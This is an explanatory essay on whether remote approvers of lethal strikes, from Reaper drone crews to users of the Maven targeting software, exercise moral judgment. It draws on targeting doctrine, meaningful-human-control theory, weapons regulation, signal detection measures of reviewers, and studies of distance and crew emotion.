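# Does a remote human in the loop still exercise moral judgment?

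## Who the remote human is and what they approve

A human in the loop is a person who must approve each action before a system takes it. Many rules for weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) require one, on the assumption that a person who has to approve an action will also judge it. That assumption seems weakest when the action is grave, the person is far away, and everything they know about it comes through a screen and with a machine's help. Armed drone crews have worked in roughly this way for more than two decades, and they are the best-studied example.

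The military calls drones remotely piloted aircraft, meaning that a crew flies them from somewhere else. The most important types here are the American MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. The Predator began in the 1990s as an unarmed surveillance aircraft and first launched a Hellfire missile in a test in February 2001. The Reaper reached Afghanistan later that decade with Hellfires and 500-pound laser-guided bombs, and it can stay in the air for most of a day. By 2014 the US Air Force was running 65 round-the-clock patrols with the two types. The Reaper production line has since closed. According to Stassis (2026), in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*, the Air Force had about 135 Reapers in May 2026, fewer than half as many as in fiscal year 2022, after combat losses in the war with Iran.

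### The crew and the people watching with them

A crew has three people. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons. The sensor operator, in the next seat, runs the camera and guides the missile with a laser. The mission intelligence coordinator passes information between the crew and the unit they are supporting, and watches for changes in weather, terrain and threats, according to Clausen's Air Force article *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*.

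Drone crews sit in a ground control station, often on another continent from the aircraft. American crews are mostly in the United States, and British crews are in Nevada or at Waddington in eastern England. The aviation outlet AIN's *Remote Control Is How The British Fly the Armed Reaper UAV* (2014) describes the Waddington station as a cabin the size of a 40-foot container. The pilot and sensor operator faced 14 screens showing the camera picture, maps, satellite images, engine readings and intelligence feeds, and the coordinator had seven more at the other end. In an eight-and-a-half-hour shift, each crew spent two two-hour periods at the controls. The picture reached them about a second late, which made landing risky, so a separate crew near the runway handled take-off and landing.

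The cameras work in daylight, low light and infrared, and a radar gives a wider view. Crews can make out more than people might expect. In *The Distance Paradox*, Lee draws on fieldwork with the two Reaper squadrons of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) between 2016 and 2018, and compares the view at full magnification with what a First World War airman saw of an enemy plane from about 100 yards. Crews also hear the troops they support by radio and telephone, and read a stream of typed chat.

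Many other people see the same pictures. At Waddington, a supervisor and staff in an operations room received further intelligence and could speak to commanders in Afghanistan or legal advisers at RAF headquarters. In the American system, imagery analysts at other sites watch the live feed and help the crew interpret it, for instance by telling a woman with a child from a man with a gun. According to Lee, the air operations centre in Qatar and various intelligence agencies also watch. The Guardian's graphic *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists ten pilots and ten sensor operators at the control centres for one 24-hour patrol, and a crew of 30 for the video alone.

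### One strike, in order

US forces distinguish deliberate strikes from dynamic ones. In a deliberate strike, staff nominate and vet the target in advance and pass it through an air operations centre, settling the legal requirements, the weapon and the estimate of civilian harm. A dynamic strike is against a target that comes up while the aircraft is already on its mission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine (2018) lists six steps for a dynamic strike: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Thompson's *Cleared hot*, an Air Force account from the years when Predators and Reapers flew side by side, reports that most strikes by the main drone wing in Nevada were dynamic. The sequence below follows that account, with details from British crews.

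First, someone nominates a target. Sometimes the crew finds it and reports it to a joint terminal attack controller, the member of the ground force who directs aircraft onto targets, and sometimes the controller calls the crew.

The crew then watches, which may last minutes when troops are under fire but can go on for weeks when the target is a particular wanted man. A Reaper pilot told Lee that crews learn when such a man eats and when he drives to the mosque, and see him playing with his children. The military calls this record of habits a pattern of life. Watching also lets the crew identify what they are looking at. A sensor operator at Waddington told AIN that he had learned to tell an insurgent digging a hole for a bomb from a farmer digging a water channel.

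While the camera stays on the target, the commander of the ground force consults two specialists. A targeteer produces the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and their property. A military lawyer checks the strike against the law of armed conflict, including proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. If the commander is satisfied, he asks the first one-star officer above him for approval. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out who may attack what and when, apply throughout and differ between countries. In Afghanistan, the British rules allowed a crew to fire only if it expected no civilian casualties. The process can take a few minutes or several hours, and in Lee's account, RAF crews might fire once for every five or six times they began it.

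Once approval arrives, the controller passes the pilot a "nine-line", a standard attack briefing, and clears the crew to attack. The pilot tells the sensor operator how the attack will go, they run through their checklists, and the pilot squeezes the trigger. The sensor operator then has to hold the laser crosshairs on the target, because the missile follows the laser. Lee sat behind a sensor operator during one strike in July 2016 and put the missile's flight at about half a minute. The crew can still divert the missile in that time. An RAF squadron commander showed journalists a video in which a crew steered a Hellfire into open ground after launch, because the man they were aiming at had moved into a compound and they did not know who else was inside.

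The aircraft usually stays overhead after a strike, and the crew may watch a family receive the body. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a review by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues of research on the psychology of drone crews, includes assessing the damage and casualties as the last stage of the crew's job.

Several people consent to different parts of one strike, so anyone who asks whether "the human" exercised judgment has to say which human they mean. The one-star officer approves a request that others have drawn up. The lawyer advises on whether it is legal. The pilot then accepts that what is on the screen is what the officer approved, and fires.

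### What software now does

In the strike described above, people did nearly all the interpreting. Software has since taken over some of the flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* lists automatic take-off and landing among the aircraft's newer features, along with control of up to three Reapers by one operator.

The larger change for moral judgment is in how targets reach the people who approve them. A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks actions, such as targets to strike, for a person to accept or reject. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of a programme begun in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),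 a Washington think tank.

Maven's computer-vision models search live drone and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. When a user selects a detected target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and follows its effects in the same program. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, appear to answer analysts' questions in ordinary language, including questions about what to do next, and to look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS describes no function that estimates civilian deaths or gives legal clearance, although the interface does include information on where civilians are.

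The system's purpose is speed. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. In March the admiral in charge of the campaign assured the public that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, but that doesn't establish how much judgment they exercise in each decision.

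### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until they approve. They are on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop if they can neither approve nor stop what it does.

These labels fit single steps better than whole weapons. A Reaper pilot is in the loop for firing, but a pilot who monitors an automatic landing is on the loop for that landing. A crew has to launch a Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres, but the missile then follows a pre-programmed course without further input from them. The labels also don't show how much work people have or how well they understand what they approve. A commander who must approve every strike that Maven helps to prepare is in the loop whether there are 3 strikes that day or 300.

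A person working with a machine's advice can trust it more or less than its reliability warrants. Trusting it too much is called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no alert came. The opposite fault, trusting the advice too little, is called algorithm aversion. The paper's example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and trusted their own mistaken reading.

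Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's deep moral beliefs. Lee acknowledges that researchers do not agree on an exact definition. They generally discuss it alongside post-traumatic stress disorder, a psychiatric diagnosis that requires exposure to serious threat or harm. One person can have both.

### Why drone crews, and where the comparison is weak

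Neither a pilot who fires from Nevada nor an official who approves a step proposed by an AI system is present where the action takes effect. Both depend on what others have chosen to show them on a screen.

Drone crews are also useful for studying oversight because they are well documented. Their work leaves video, audio and transcripts that researchers can go through one exchange at a time. Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer who had flown both the Predator and the Reaper, interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed someone by remote control. Lee conducted 90 interviews in the RAF's Reaper community. Norrholm and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2023 and found 48 peer-reviewed articles, 15 books and eight government or military reports.

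The main weakness of the comparison is that most studies of crews predate AI recommendations, or at least their use on anything like the present scale. The crews whom Campo and Lee interviewed worked with controllers, analysts and commanders, and had often watched the target themselves for hours or weeks. A person at a Maven screen may start from a box that software has drawn around something they have never seen before. The older studies can therefore show how distance, a screen and a chain of command affect judgment, but very little about how a machine's recommendation affects it.

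The evidence for that has to come from experiments. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify targets in a hypothetical scenario and then reconsider with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. This isolates the adviser's effect, which no record of a real strike could do. But the cadets were answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody would die if they got it wrong.

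## Deciding what would count as a moral judgment

The West Point cadets only had to identify targets, and the experimenters knew the right answers. A person who approves a real strike has to decide more than what the target is. People disagree about whether a human in the loop exercises judgment partly because they use "judgment" to mean different things.

### One strike, three questions

Suppose a drone crew has spent four days watching a man who, according to an informant, plants roadside bombs. He is now digging beside a road, 40 metres from a house.

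The factual check is whether the action matches its description, such as whether this is the man the informant named, whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, and whether anyone is in the house. These questions have true answers, even if nobody at a screen can be certain of them, and a better camera or another day of watching would help answer them.

The rule check covers whether the action complies with the law, the rules of engagement or a policy. This includes whether the man is a lawful target, whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive and whether the right officer has approved. One country's rules can allow an action that another's forbid. If the crew expected the blast to injure someone in the house, the British rules in Afghanistan would have forbidden the strike, though the law on proportionality might have allowed it.

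A person makes a moral judgment when they weigh the reasons themselves, decide whether the action ought to be done, and have the power to act on that decision. Suppose the crew has the right man, the house is empty and the strike is lawful. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but seldom requires them, so someone still has to decide whether to kill him. He may be sixteen, and a patrol could perhaps arrest him on his way home. But a convoy is due in an hour, and soldiers may die if the crew waits.

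Checking a strike against the rules also takes skill, because no table shows how many injured civilians are "excessive" for killing one bomb-layer. Lawyers often mean this skill by "human judgment". Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, defines human judgment as discernment about the rules of war, which requires a person to analyse the particular circumstances and determine whether the target is lawful. Someone could meet this demanding standard without ever asking whether the strike was right.

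### Meaningful human control

When campaigners and diplomats have discussed what a human must contribute, they have mostly been talking about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In the 2010s many of them settled on the phrase "meaningful human control". The idea was that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. The phrase attracted wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant.

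*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its definition of meaningful human control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. According to that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was able to respond to strong reasons for or against acting, which a phobia or a powerful drug can prevent. The process must also be the person's own, rather than the result of brainwashing. The paper applies this theory to a whole arrangement of people, software and weapons, and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

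The first is tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to follow the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and the relevant facts about the world. If those facts change in a way that matters morally, the behaviour has to change too. Their example is a military method for finding out whether children are at a target. The method tracks that fact if it would report children when they were there and would not report them when they were absent. A system can give correct answers now and still fail this condition. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but was found to be detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

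The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits very well but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon for lack of training. Nobody then meets the condition, even though everyone involved means well.

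These conditions apply to the system as a whole, so they don't settle whether the person who approves an action is judging it. The reasons that a system tracks may be those of a designer or a legislator, and the person who understands it may be several steps away from the decision. A weapon could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the officer who reviews its targets approves all of them. Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee that the weapon is used decently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count this as meaningful human control, since the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame. Similarly, a bad moral judgment still counts as a moral judgment.

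### Can rules do the work instead?

In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser deny that moral judgment is a matter of applying the right rules. If it were, a thorough enough rule check would include it. They argue that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone could write that judgment down as a complete list of principles, and that because nobody can, a machine cannot exercise it. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) sets out and criticises their argument.

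They draw on John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy for the second premise. McDowell held that mechanically applying any moral code, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases. Dancy goes further and holds that general principles play no part in moral judgment, which always responds to the particular case.

The first premise is the weaker one. As Philosophical Disquisitions points out, a machine that learns from examples doesn't need its programmers to spell out the principles. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, have strengthened this objection since 2015. But the second premise has a consequence for people, whatever machines can do. If no list of rules captures moral judgment, an officer who works through a checklist and approves whatever passes hasn't exercised it either.

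It is less clear that having moral judgment matters. Purves and his co-authors distinguish empirical mistakes, such as attacking the wrong person, from practical ones, such as firing too late, and from moral ones. They concede that machines might make fewer mistakes of the first two kinds. The blog then supposes a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks an inappropriate target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. With these invented figures, 1,000 attacks would include 200 wrongful targets for the soldier and 50 for the machine. It would be odd to justify the additional 150 to their families by saying that the soldier acted for better reasons. Purves and his co-authors grant some of this, but reply that the ethics of war requires those who fight to act for the right moral reasons, not merely to do what those reasons require.

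The same argument applies to rules that humans follow. The British rule against expected civilian casualties protected people on the ground whether or not the crew cared about them. Conscience varies from one crew to the next, and it doesn't always favour restraint. A pilot listening on the radio to soldiers under fire may sincerely believe that saving them justifies more civilian deaths than the rules allow.

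This is a strong argument for having strict rules, but a weaker one for relying on nothing else, because the people who wrote the rules will not have foreseen every case. One way to keep the benefits of both rules and moral judgment is to let the person refuse, on moral grounds, an action that has passed the factual and rule checks, but not approve one that has failed them. The argument does suggest that some approvals need no moral judgment. An organisation that believes this of its own approvals should call them rule checks, and not tell the public that a human is making the moral decision.

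### What the official standards require

The main American policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define those levels or require a person to approve each target. Those who authorise or operate such weapons must take appropriate care and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. This amounts to a rule check and implies a factual check, since nobody can apply the law without knowing the facts. "Human judgment" could include moral judgment, but the directive doesn't require it.

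The directive is about weapons, so it largely doesn't cover software that only recommends targets to a person. In *The End of the Loop*, the American military lawyer DiNapoli (2026) identifies a regulatory gap for AI in target development and notes that the United States has not expressly adopted a single standard for AI in targeting. DiNapoli would also stop describing humans as "in the loop", partly because the phrase sets no threshold for the quality of their involvement.

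The United Nations talks have produced little beyond a definition. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under a treaty on conventional weapons adopted a report by consensus. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the report describes these systems as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A system that needs a person's approval for every strike would normally not meet that definition. But the boundary is blurred because the definition depends on what a combination can do. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* warns that it might cover sensors and analytical software simply because they could feed an autonomous weapon.

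Earlier drafts said more about the human. The November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), which puts judgement before control, describes this wording as the group's replacement for "meaningful human control". The chair later moved the wording from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project.

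The adopted report still refers to control and human judgment, but governments disagree about what these references imply. According to a UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that they create no legal standard beyond existing law and don't require constant direct human control. Morales (2026) reported in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* that the text defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them.

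Supporters of a treaty hoped that the review conference in November would open negotiations. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the conference ended on 21 November without doing so, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its content and legal status open. At the end of 2026, the UN text therefore adds no binding duty to the existing law of armed conflict. That law requires attackers to verify their targets and to weigh civilian harm, which covers the factual check and the rule check.

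Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives much more detail about the human, although the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The article covers "high-risk" AI, such as systems that rank job applicants or assess loan applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, which picks people out by their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

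Article 14 thus requires the means to make a good factual check and the power to refuse. Because its stated purpose is to prevent risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, it also requires part of a rule check. It doesn't require anyone to decide whether the action ought to be done. Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would delay this until 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Anyone relying on Article 14 should check which date now applies to their kind of system.

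### Five conditions for a moral judgment

An approver could satisfy all of these standards without making a moral judgment, so anyone looking for one has to check for it separately. The definition of a moral judgment suggests where to look. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why a person's mere presence in the loop isn't enough. The person may lack information or options, be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, misunderstand the system, or be able to influence only the parts of the process that matter least. Combined with the definition, these points yield five conditions.

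1. The person grasps the stakes. Nobody can weigh a death that they don't register as a death. In practice, the approver should be able to say who will be affected and how badly.

2. The person has the relevant facts. For a strike, these include who else is nearby and how sure anyone is of the target's identity, as well as what would happen if nobody fired.

3. The person has time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the image of someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. That person may know what the button does, and may care, but has no chance to think about it.

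4. The person forms a view independent of the machine. The reasons must be ones that they have weighed themselves. They can use the machine's advice, as they might use a colleague's, but they need some way of noticing when it is wrong. Experiments can test this by giving people bad advice and counting how many follow it.

5. The person can refuse. The definition requires the power to act on the answer. A refusal has to stop or delay the action, at a price that an ordinary person could bear. Someone who carries the blame for a decision that they could not have changed doesn't meet this condition.

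All five conditions are necessary, so an approval that clearly fails one of them isn't a moral judgment. Meeting all five doesn't prove that a judgment took place, because an officer with good information, plenty of time and full authority can still approve a strike without thinking about it.

Villar thinks that decision-support systems fail the second condition. In her account, such a system selects data by its own statistical measures of relevance and turns them into a target profile, but the operator never sees the context that gave the data their meaning. The operator's approval therefore becomes a "nominal input". She has no such objection to software that displays information and leaves people to work out who may be a lawful target. This distinction is useful, but her conclusion is too general, since Maven's users, for example, see the pictures as well as the software's labels. Whether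 operators recover the context depends on what other material they can open and whether they have time to open it.

### Scoring a reviewer

Signal detection theory tests whether a reviewer is paying attention by comparing how often they reject bad proposals with how often they reject good ones. This is better evidence than the number of proposals rejected, which organisations often cite but which is a poor measure of attention.

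Suppose 1,000 proposals reach a reviewer and 20 are wrong. The reviewer rejects 70% of the wrong ones, which is 14, and 5% of the 980 sound ones, which is 49. That makes 63 rejections and an approval rate of 93.7%. A second reviewer pays no attention and rejects 6.3% of proposals at random. The approval rate is again 93.7%, but this reviewer catches only about one of the 20 wrong proposals.

The measure that separates them is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

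d′ = z(share of wrong proposals rejected) − z(share of sound proposals rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 70% into about 0.52 and 5% into about −1.64, so the first reviewer's d′ is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.2. The random reviewer rejects wrong and sound proposals at the same rate, so the two terms cancel and d′ is 0. A rubber stamp, which rejects neither kind, also has a d′ of 0.

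One way to picture d′ is to suppose that every proposal looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects any proposal above a certain level of suspicion. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and it doesn't depend on where the reviewer sets that level. The standard formula assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, which will only be roughly true of real proposals.

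A third reviewer is as perceptive as the first but more cautious, and rejects 20% of the sound proposals.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals rejected (of 20) | Sound proposals rejected (of 980) | Approval rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 14 | 49 | 93.7% | 2.2 |
| Attentive and more cautious | 18 | 196 | 78.6% | 2.2 |
| Random | about 1 | about 62 | 93.7% | 0 |

The cautious reviewer catches four more wrong proposals and refuses 147 more sound ones. Whether that is better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is, which d′ does not measure. If the proposals are strikes, most people would accept many delays to prevent four wrongful killings.

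An ordinary log records approvals and rejections, but not which proposals were wrong. To measure whether the reviewer catches errors, the organisation can mix in test cases that it knows to be wrong, and block them from taking effect if the reviewer approves them. Airport security services similarly project images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. The test cases have to look like ordinary work, or the reviewer will learn to spot the test instead of the error. The organisation also needs a sample of proposals that it has confirmed to be sound, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every test case.

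Twenty planted cases are enough to identify a reviewer who is rubber-stamping, since someone who rejects 6.3% of cases at random has almost no chance of catching 14 of them. They are too few to measure precisely how well reviewers do when they are trying. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 might have a true catch rate between about 46% and 88%, at the 95% confidence level. With 70 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%.

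Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a reviewer's decisions match an answer key, so it suits the factual check and the clearer parts of the rule check. It doesn't measure moral weighing, because nobody has an answer key for whether the crew should have killed the man by the road when a patrol might have arrested him. If a reviewer refuses an accurate and lawful strike because it seems wrong to them, their d′ falls because the refusal counts as rejecting a sound proposal.

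A different kind of planted case comes closer to testing moral judgment. The organisation can write pairs of proposals that both pass the factual and rule checks but differ in one morally important respect, such as whether an arrest is possible, and give the reviewer the two proposals some weeks apart. This applies the idea of tracking to a person, by testing whether their response changes when the reasons do. No single pair has a correct answer, because a reviewer may notice the difference and reasonably decide that it doesn't outweigh the rest. But if a reviewer gives both proposals the same answer in every pair, and never mentions the differences when asked to explain, it is hard to believe that they are weighing them.

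## Testing whether distance dulls the sense of what is at stake

Of the five conditions, critics most often expect a remote crew to fail at grasping the stakes. Most people would find it very hard to kill someone standing in front of them, so they would probably find it easier to kill someone on another continent whom they see only on a screen. If so, an approver could have good information, plenty of time and the power to refuse, and still fail to weigh a death because it doesn't feel like one.

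### Why distance might dull conscience

The best-known version of this argument is in *On Killing*, where the retired American officer Dave Grossman argues that most people strongly resist killing another human being, and that the resistance weakens as physical distance grows. The Predator pilot Dave Blair and the counsellor Karen House explain in *Avengers in Wrath* (2017) that hand-to-hand fighting, at one end of Grossman's scale, involves all five senses. A sniper is further away but still watches one person and has to guess what that person will do next. A gunner who shells a square on a map knows that the shells kill people, but may not feel it until later.

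Grossman also writes that he has never found anyone who refused to kill from the greatest distances, or who suffered psychiatric trauma from doing it. Campo points out that *On Killing* gives no data for either claim. Later research goes against the claim about trauma. According to the introduction to *Aether Volume 2 Number 3*, the historian Heather Venable found clear evidence that Second World War bomber crews suffered something like moral injury, despite being far from the people they bombed.

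Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s give the argument better support. An experimenter told participants to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* recounts that participants obeyed less when the victim was physically closer.

The psychologist Albert Bandura described a different mechanism, moral disengagement, by which people switch off their own moral standards while they do harm. One method is euphemism. Bandura's examples from American drone crews include "jackpot" and "touchdown", and Lee heard RAF crews say "collateral damage". But people also use euphemisms without drones, and even without much distance. After a raid on Cologne, the British bomber pilot Leonard Cheshire wrote that the morale of the German citizen was burning, although German citizens were burning too. Moving an approver closer to the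 target would therefore not prevent this.

Critics of drones combined these ideas when they accused operators of a "PlayStation mentality", meaning that operators see "mere blips on a screen" and so attack more readily. The accusation depends partly on what the screen shows, and Lee thinks many critics made it without knowing how clear the pictures were. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* also mentions drone pilots' "lack of direct visual feedback", although crews watch the missile land and often keep watching afterwards.

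### The ladybug experiments

Researchers can't randomly assign people to kill others from near or far. In 2017, the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues used ladybugs as the victims instead, because people like ladybugs and would presumably be reluctant to hurt them.

In an experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, researchers told 317 students that they were testing a machine for killing insects, and showed them how a conveyor belt dropped ladybugs into a grinder. Each student then got ten ladybugs in clear capsules and was told to kill at least two, and as many more as they liked. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from another room, where they could see and hear it by video call. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs were killed.

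The remote students killed more ladybugs than those in the same room. The researchers had also told some of the remote group that the machine was nearby and others that it was across the country, in Virginia according to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017). The stated distance made no significant difference.

Members of the same team repeated the comparison with 205 students in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026). This time the remote group killed an average of 4.96 ladybugs beyond the required two, against 4.37 for the group in the same room, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.19). The difference in negative emotion was clearer, with the remote group averaging 5.06 on a nine-point scale and the others 5.91 (p = 0.003).

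To find out why, Katz and colleagues also asked the students whether they had focused on the big picture or the details, whether the benefits of using the machine outweighed the drawbacks, how vivid and real the task felt, and how far away the machine and the insects seemed. Only this sense of distance differed significantly between the groups, and it accounted statistically for about 30% of the difference in emotion. Students who felt less bad also killed more, which could mean that bad feelings had held the others back. But the students filled in the questionnaire afterwards, and a student who had just ground up ten ladybugs had a motive to say that it wasn't upsetting. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the order of events.

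The two experiments suggest that killing through a screen is less upsetting, and that people may do slightly more of it. They are weaker evidence about judgment, because all the ladybugs were alike. The students had no reason to kill one and spare another, and no way to show that they could tell a good reason from a bad one. The remote students also knew what the machine was supposed to do, so they could feel less upset about a death and still understand that it was one.

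### What crews reported

Joseph Campo's study is the most direct evidence on people who have killed by remote control. He interviewed 60 pilots and 51 sensor operators, usually for about 50 minutes, and asked how they felt before and after their first kill, how it affected their relationships and what they thought about their work. All but three remembered physical signs of nerves before or during their first strike, such as shaking hands or a racing heart, and one told him, "I could hardly talk, nothing would come out."

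After the first kill, 82 of the 111 (74%) had a significant emotional response. Of these, 63 had positive feelings and 36 had negative ones, so 17 had both. Those with both typically felt pride in helping the troops and sadness at having taken a life. For ten people, the negative feelings lasted more than two days.

These totals show that crews feel something, but they don't establish that the feelings were about the person who died. Pilots may be nervous because they are afraid of missing. Lee's interviewees knew that many other people might be watching, and that their squadron would replay the video at the morning briefing. Some of the distress Campo recorded was also about performance. One sensor operator was angry for days because his first shot missed and he needed a second to kill the enemy.

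A better test is whether the response changes with the stakes. Campo compared first strikes with strikes in which friendly troops were in danger, or in which the crew damaged something beyond the target, unintentionally hurt someone, or nearly did so.

| Type of strike | Any emotional response | Negative response | Response that disrupted work or home life |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike, if none of those below | 71.6% | 27.9% | 5.5% |
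| Friendly troops in danger | 89.5% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Actual or near damage beyond the target | 77.8% | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| Actual or near unintended casualties | 81.8% | 72.7% | 27.3% |

The crews therefore reacted most negatively when they had hurt or nearly hurt the wrong people. The differences in negative responses were statistically significant for all three kinds of strike, but those in the last column were not. Campo describes a negative response as 7.2 times more likely after unintended casualties, but that figure is an odds ratio. The rate was about 2.6 times as high.

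He withheld the number of strikes in each group for security reasons, but the percentages fit groups as small as 19, 9 and 11. People may also remember their worst strikes best. Even so, this pattern would be hard to explain if crews saw only blips.

Campo also found that crews who had fired using high-definition video reported no change in their reactions, although some said they saw more gore. No one reported a distinctive reaction to killing a person they had tracked for a long time.

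None of Campo's 111 interviewees thought that flying a drone was like playing a video game. They weren't unusually keen gamers either, averaging 2.4 hours a week. About half hadn't played at all in the previous three months, and the heaviest player reported 30 hours a week. These figures are well below the one Campo cites from Christopher Coker's *Warrior Geeks*, which claims that drone pilots come from a generation that spends more than 80 hours a week gaming online.

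Lee, who interviewed members of the RAF's Reaper community, calls the combination of great physical distance and close visual contact the "distance paradox". He compares Reaper crews with James McCudden, a First World War airman who fired at a German plane from close by but then watched it hit the ground from a height of up to 9,000 feet. A Reaper crew is thousands of miles from the target but sees the death and its aftermath much more closely than McCudden did.

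A mission intelligence coordinator whom Lee calls Jamie had served on the ground in Afghanistan and joined the Reaper force to make a positive difference. His crew's first strike with him was on a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives, and it killed several civilians. The crew kept watching for hours while people removed the bodies. Others saw killings they could not stop. Eighteen hours after coming home from helping on a school trip, a sensor operator was at work watching someone behead a prisoner.

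Reactions varied widely. Almost everyone described surges of adrenaline, and one sensor operator held his breath until his missile hit, then said his heart was beating out of his chest. But a very experienced crew member told Lee that he felt "absolutely cold" when he killed someone and that his heart rate barely moved. A former crew member called Ken said he had enjoyed the work and missed it. Neither man's reaction shows that he misunderstood what he was doing, so an approver's emotion is an unreliable measure of whether they grasp the stakes.

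### How far to trust the interviews

Campo was a serving lieutenant colonel who interviewed colleagues, many of them junior to him, about their feelings. He wrote down their answers by hand and sorted them into categories himself. He kept the interviews anonymous, which will have helped, but some of his questions, such as "how do you know it's not a video game?", invited a particular answer. Crews had heard that comparison for years and resented it, so few would have accepted it in front of a fellow drone pilot, even if they privately agreed with it.

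Campo's sample included few people who had left. An Air Force psychologist estimated for him that fewer than ten crew members in the largest command had been taken off flying duties over four years because of trauma from combat work. That figure leaves out anyone who quietly asked for a transfer or left the service. If the most troubled people left, Campo's numbers understate distress. Military pride could also lead people to hide it. But crews who wanted the public to take their work seriously had a reason to exaggerate how engaged they were, and the net effect of these biases is unknown.

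Lee is an academic, not a serving officer. He also interviewed husbands, wives and partners, so he could partly check what crew members said about themselves. Ken's wife agreed that he seemed relatively unaffected. Another interviewee's wife had come home after an intense period of operations and almost collapsed in tears. But the RAF gave Lee his access and published his article in its own journal.

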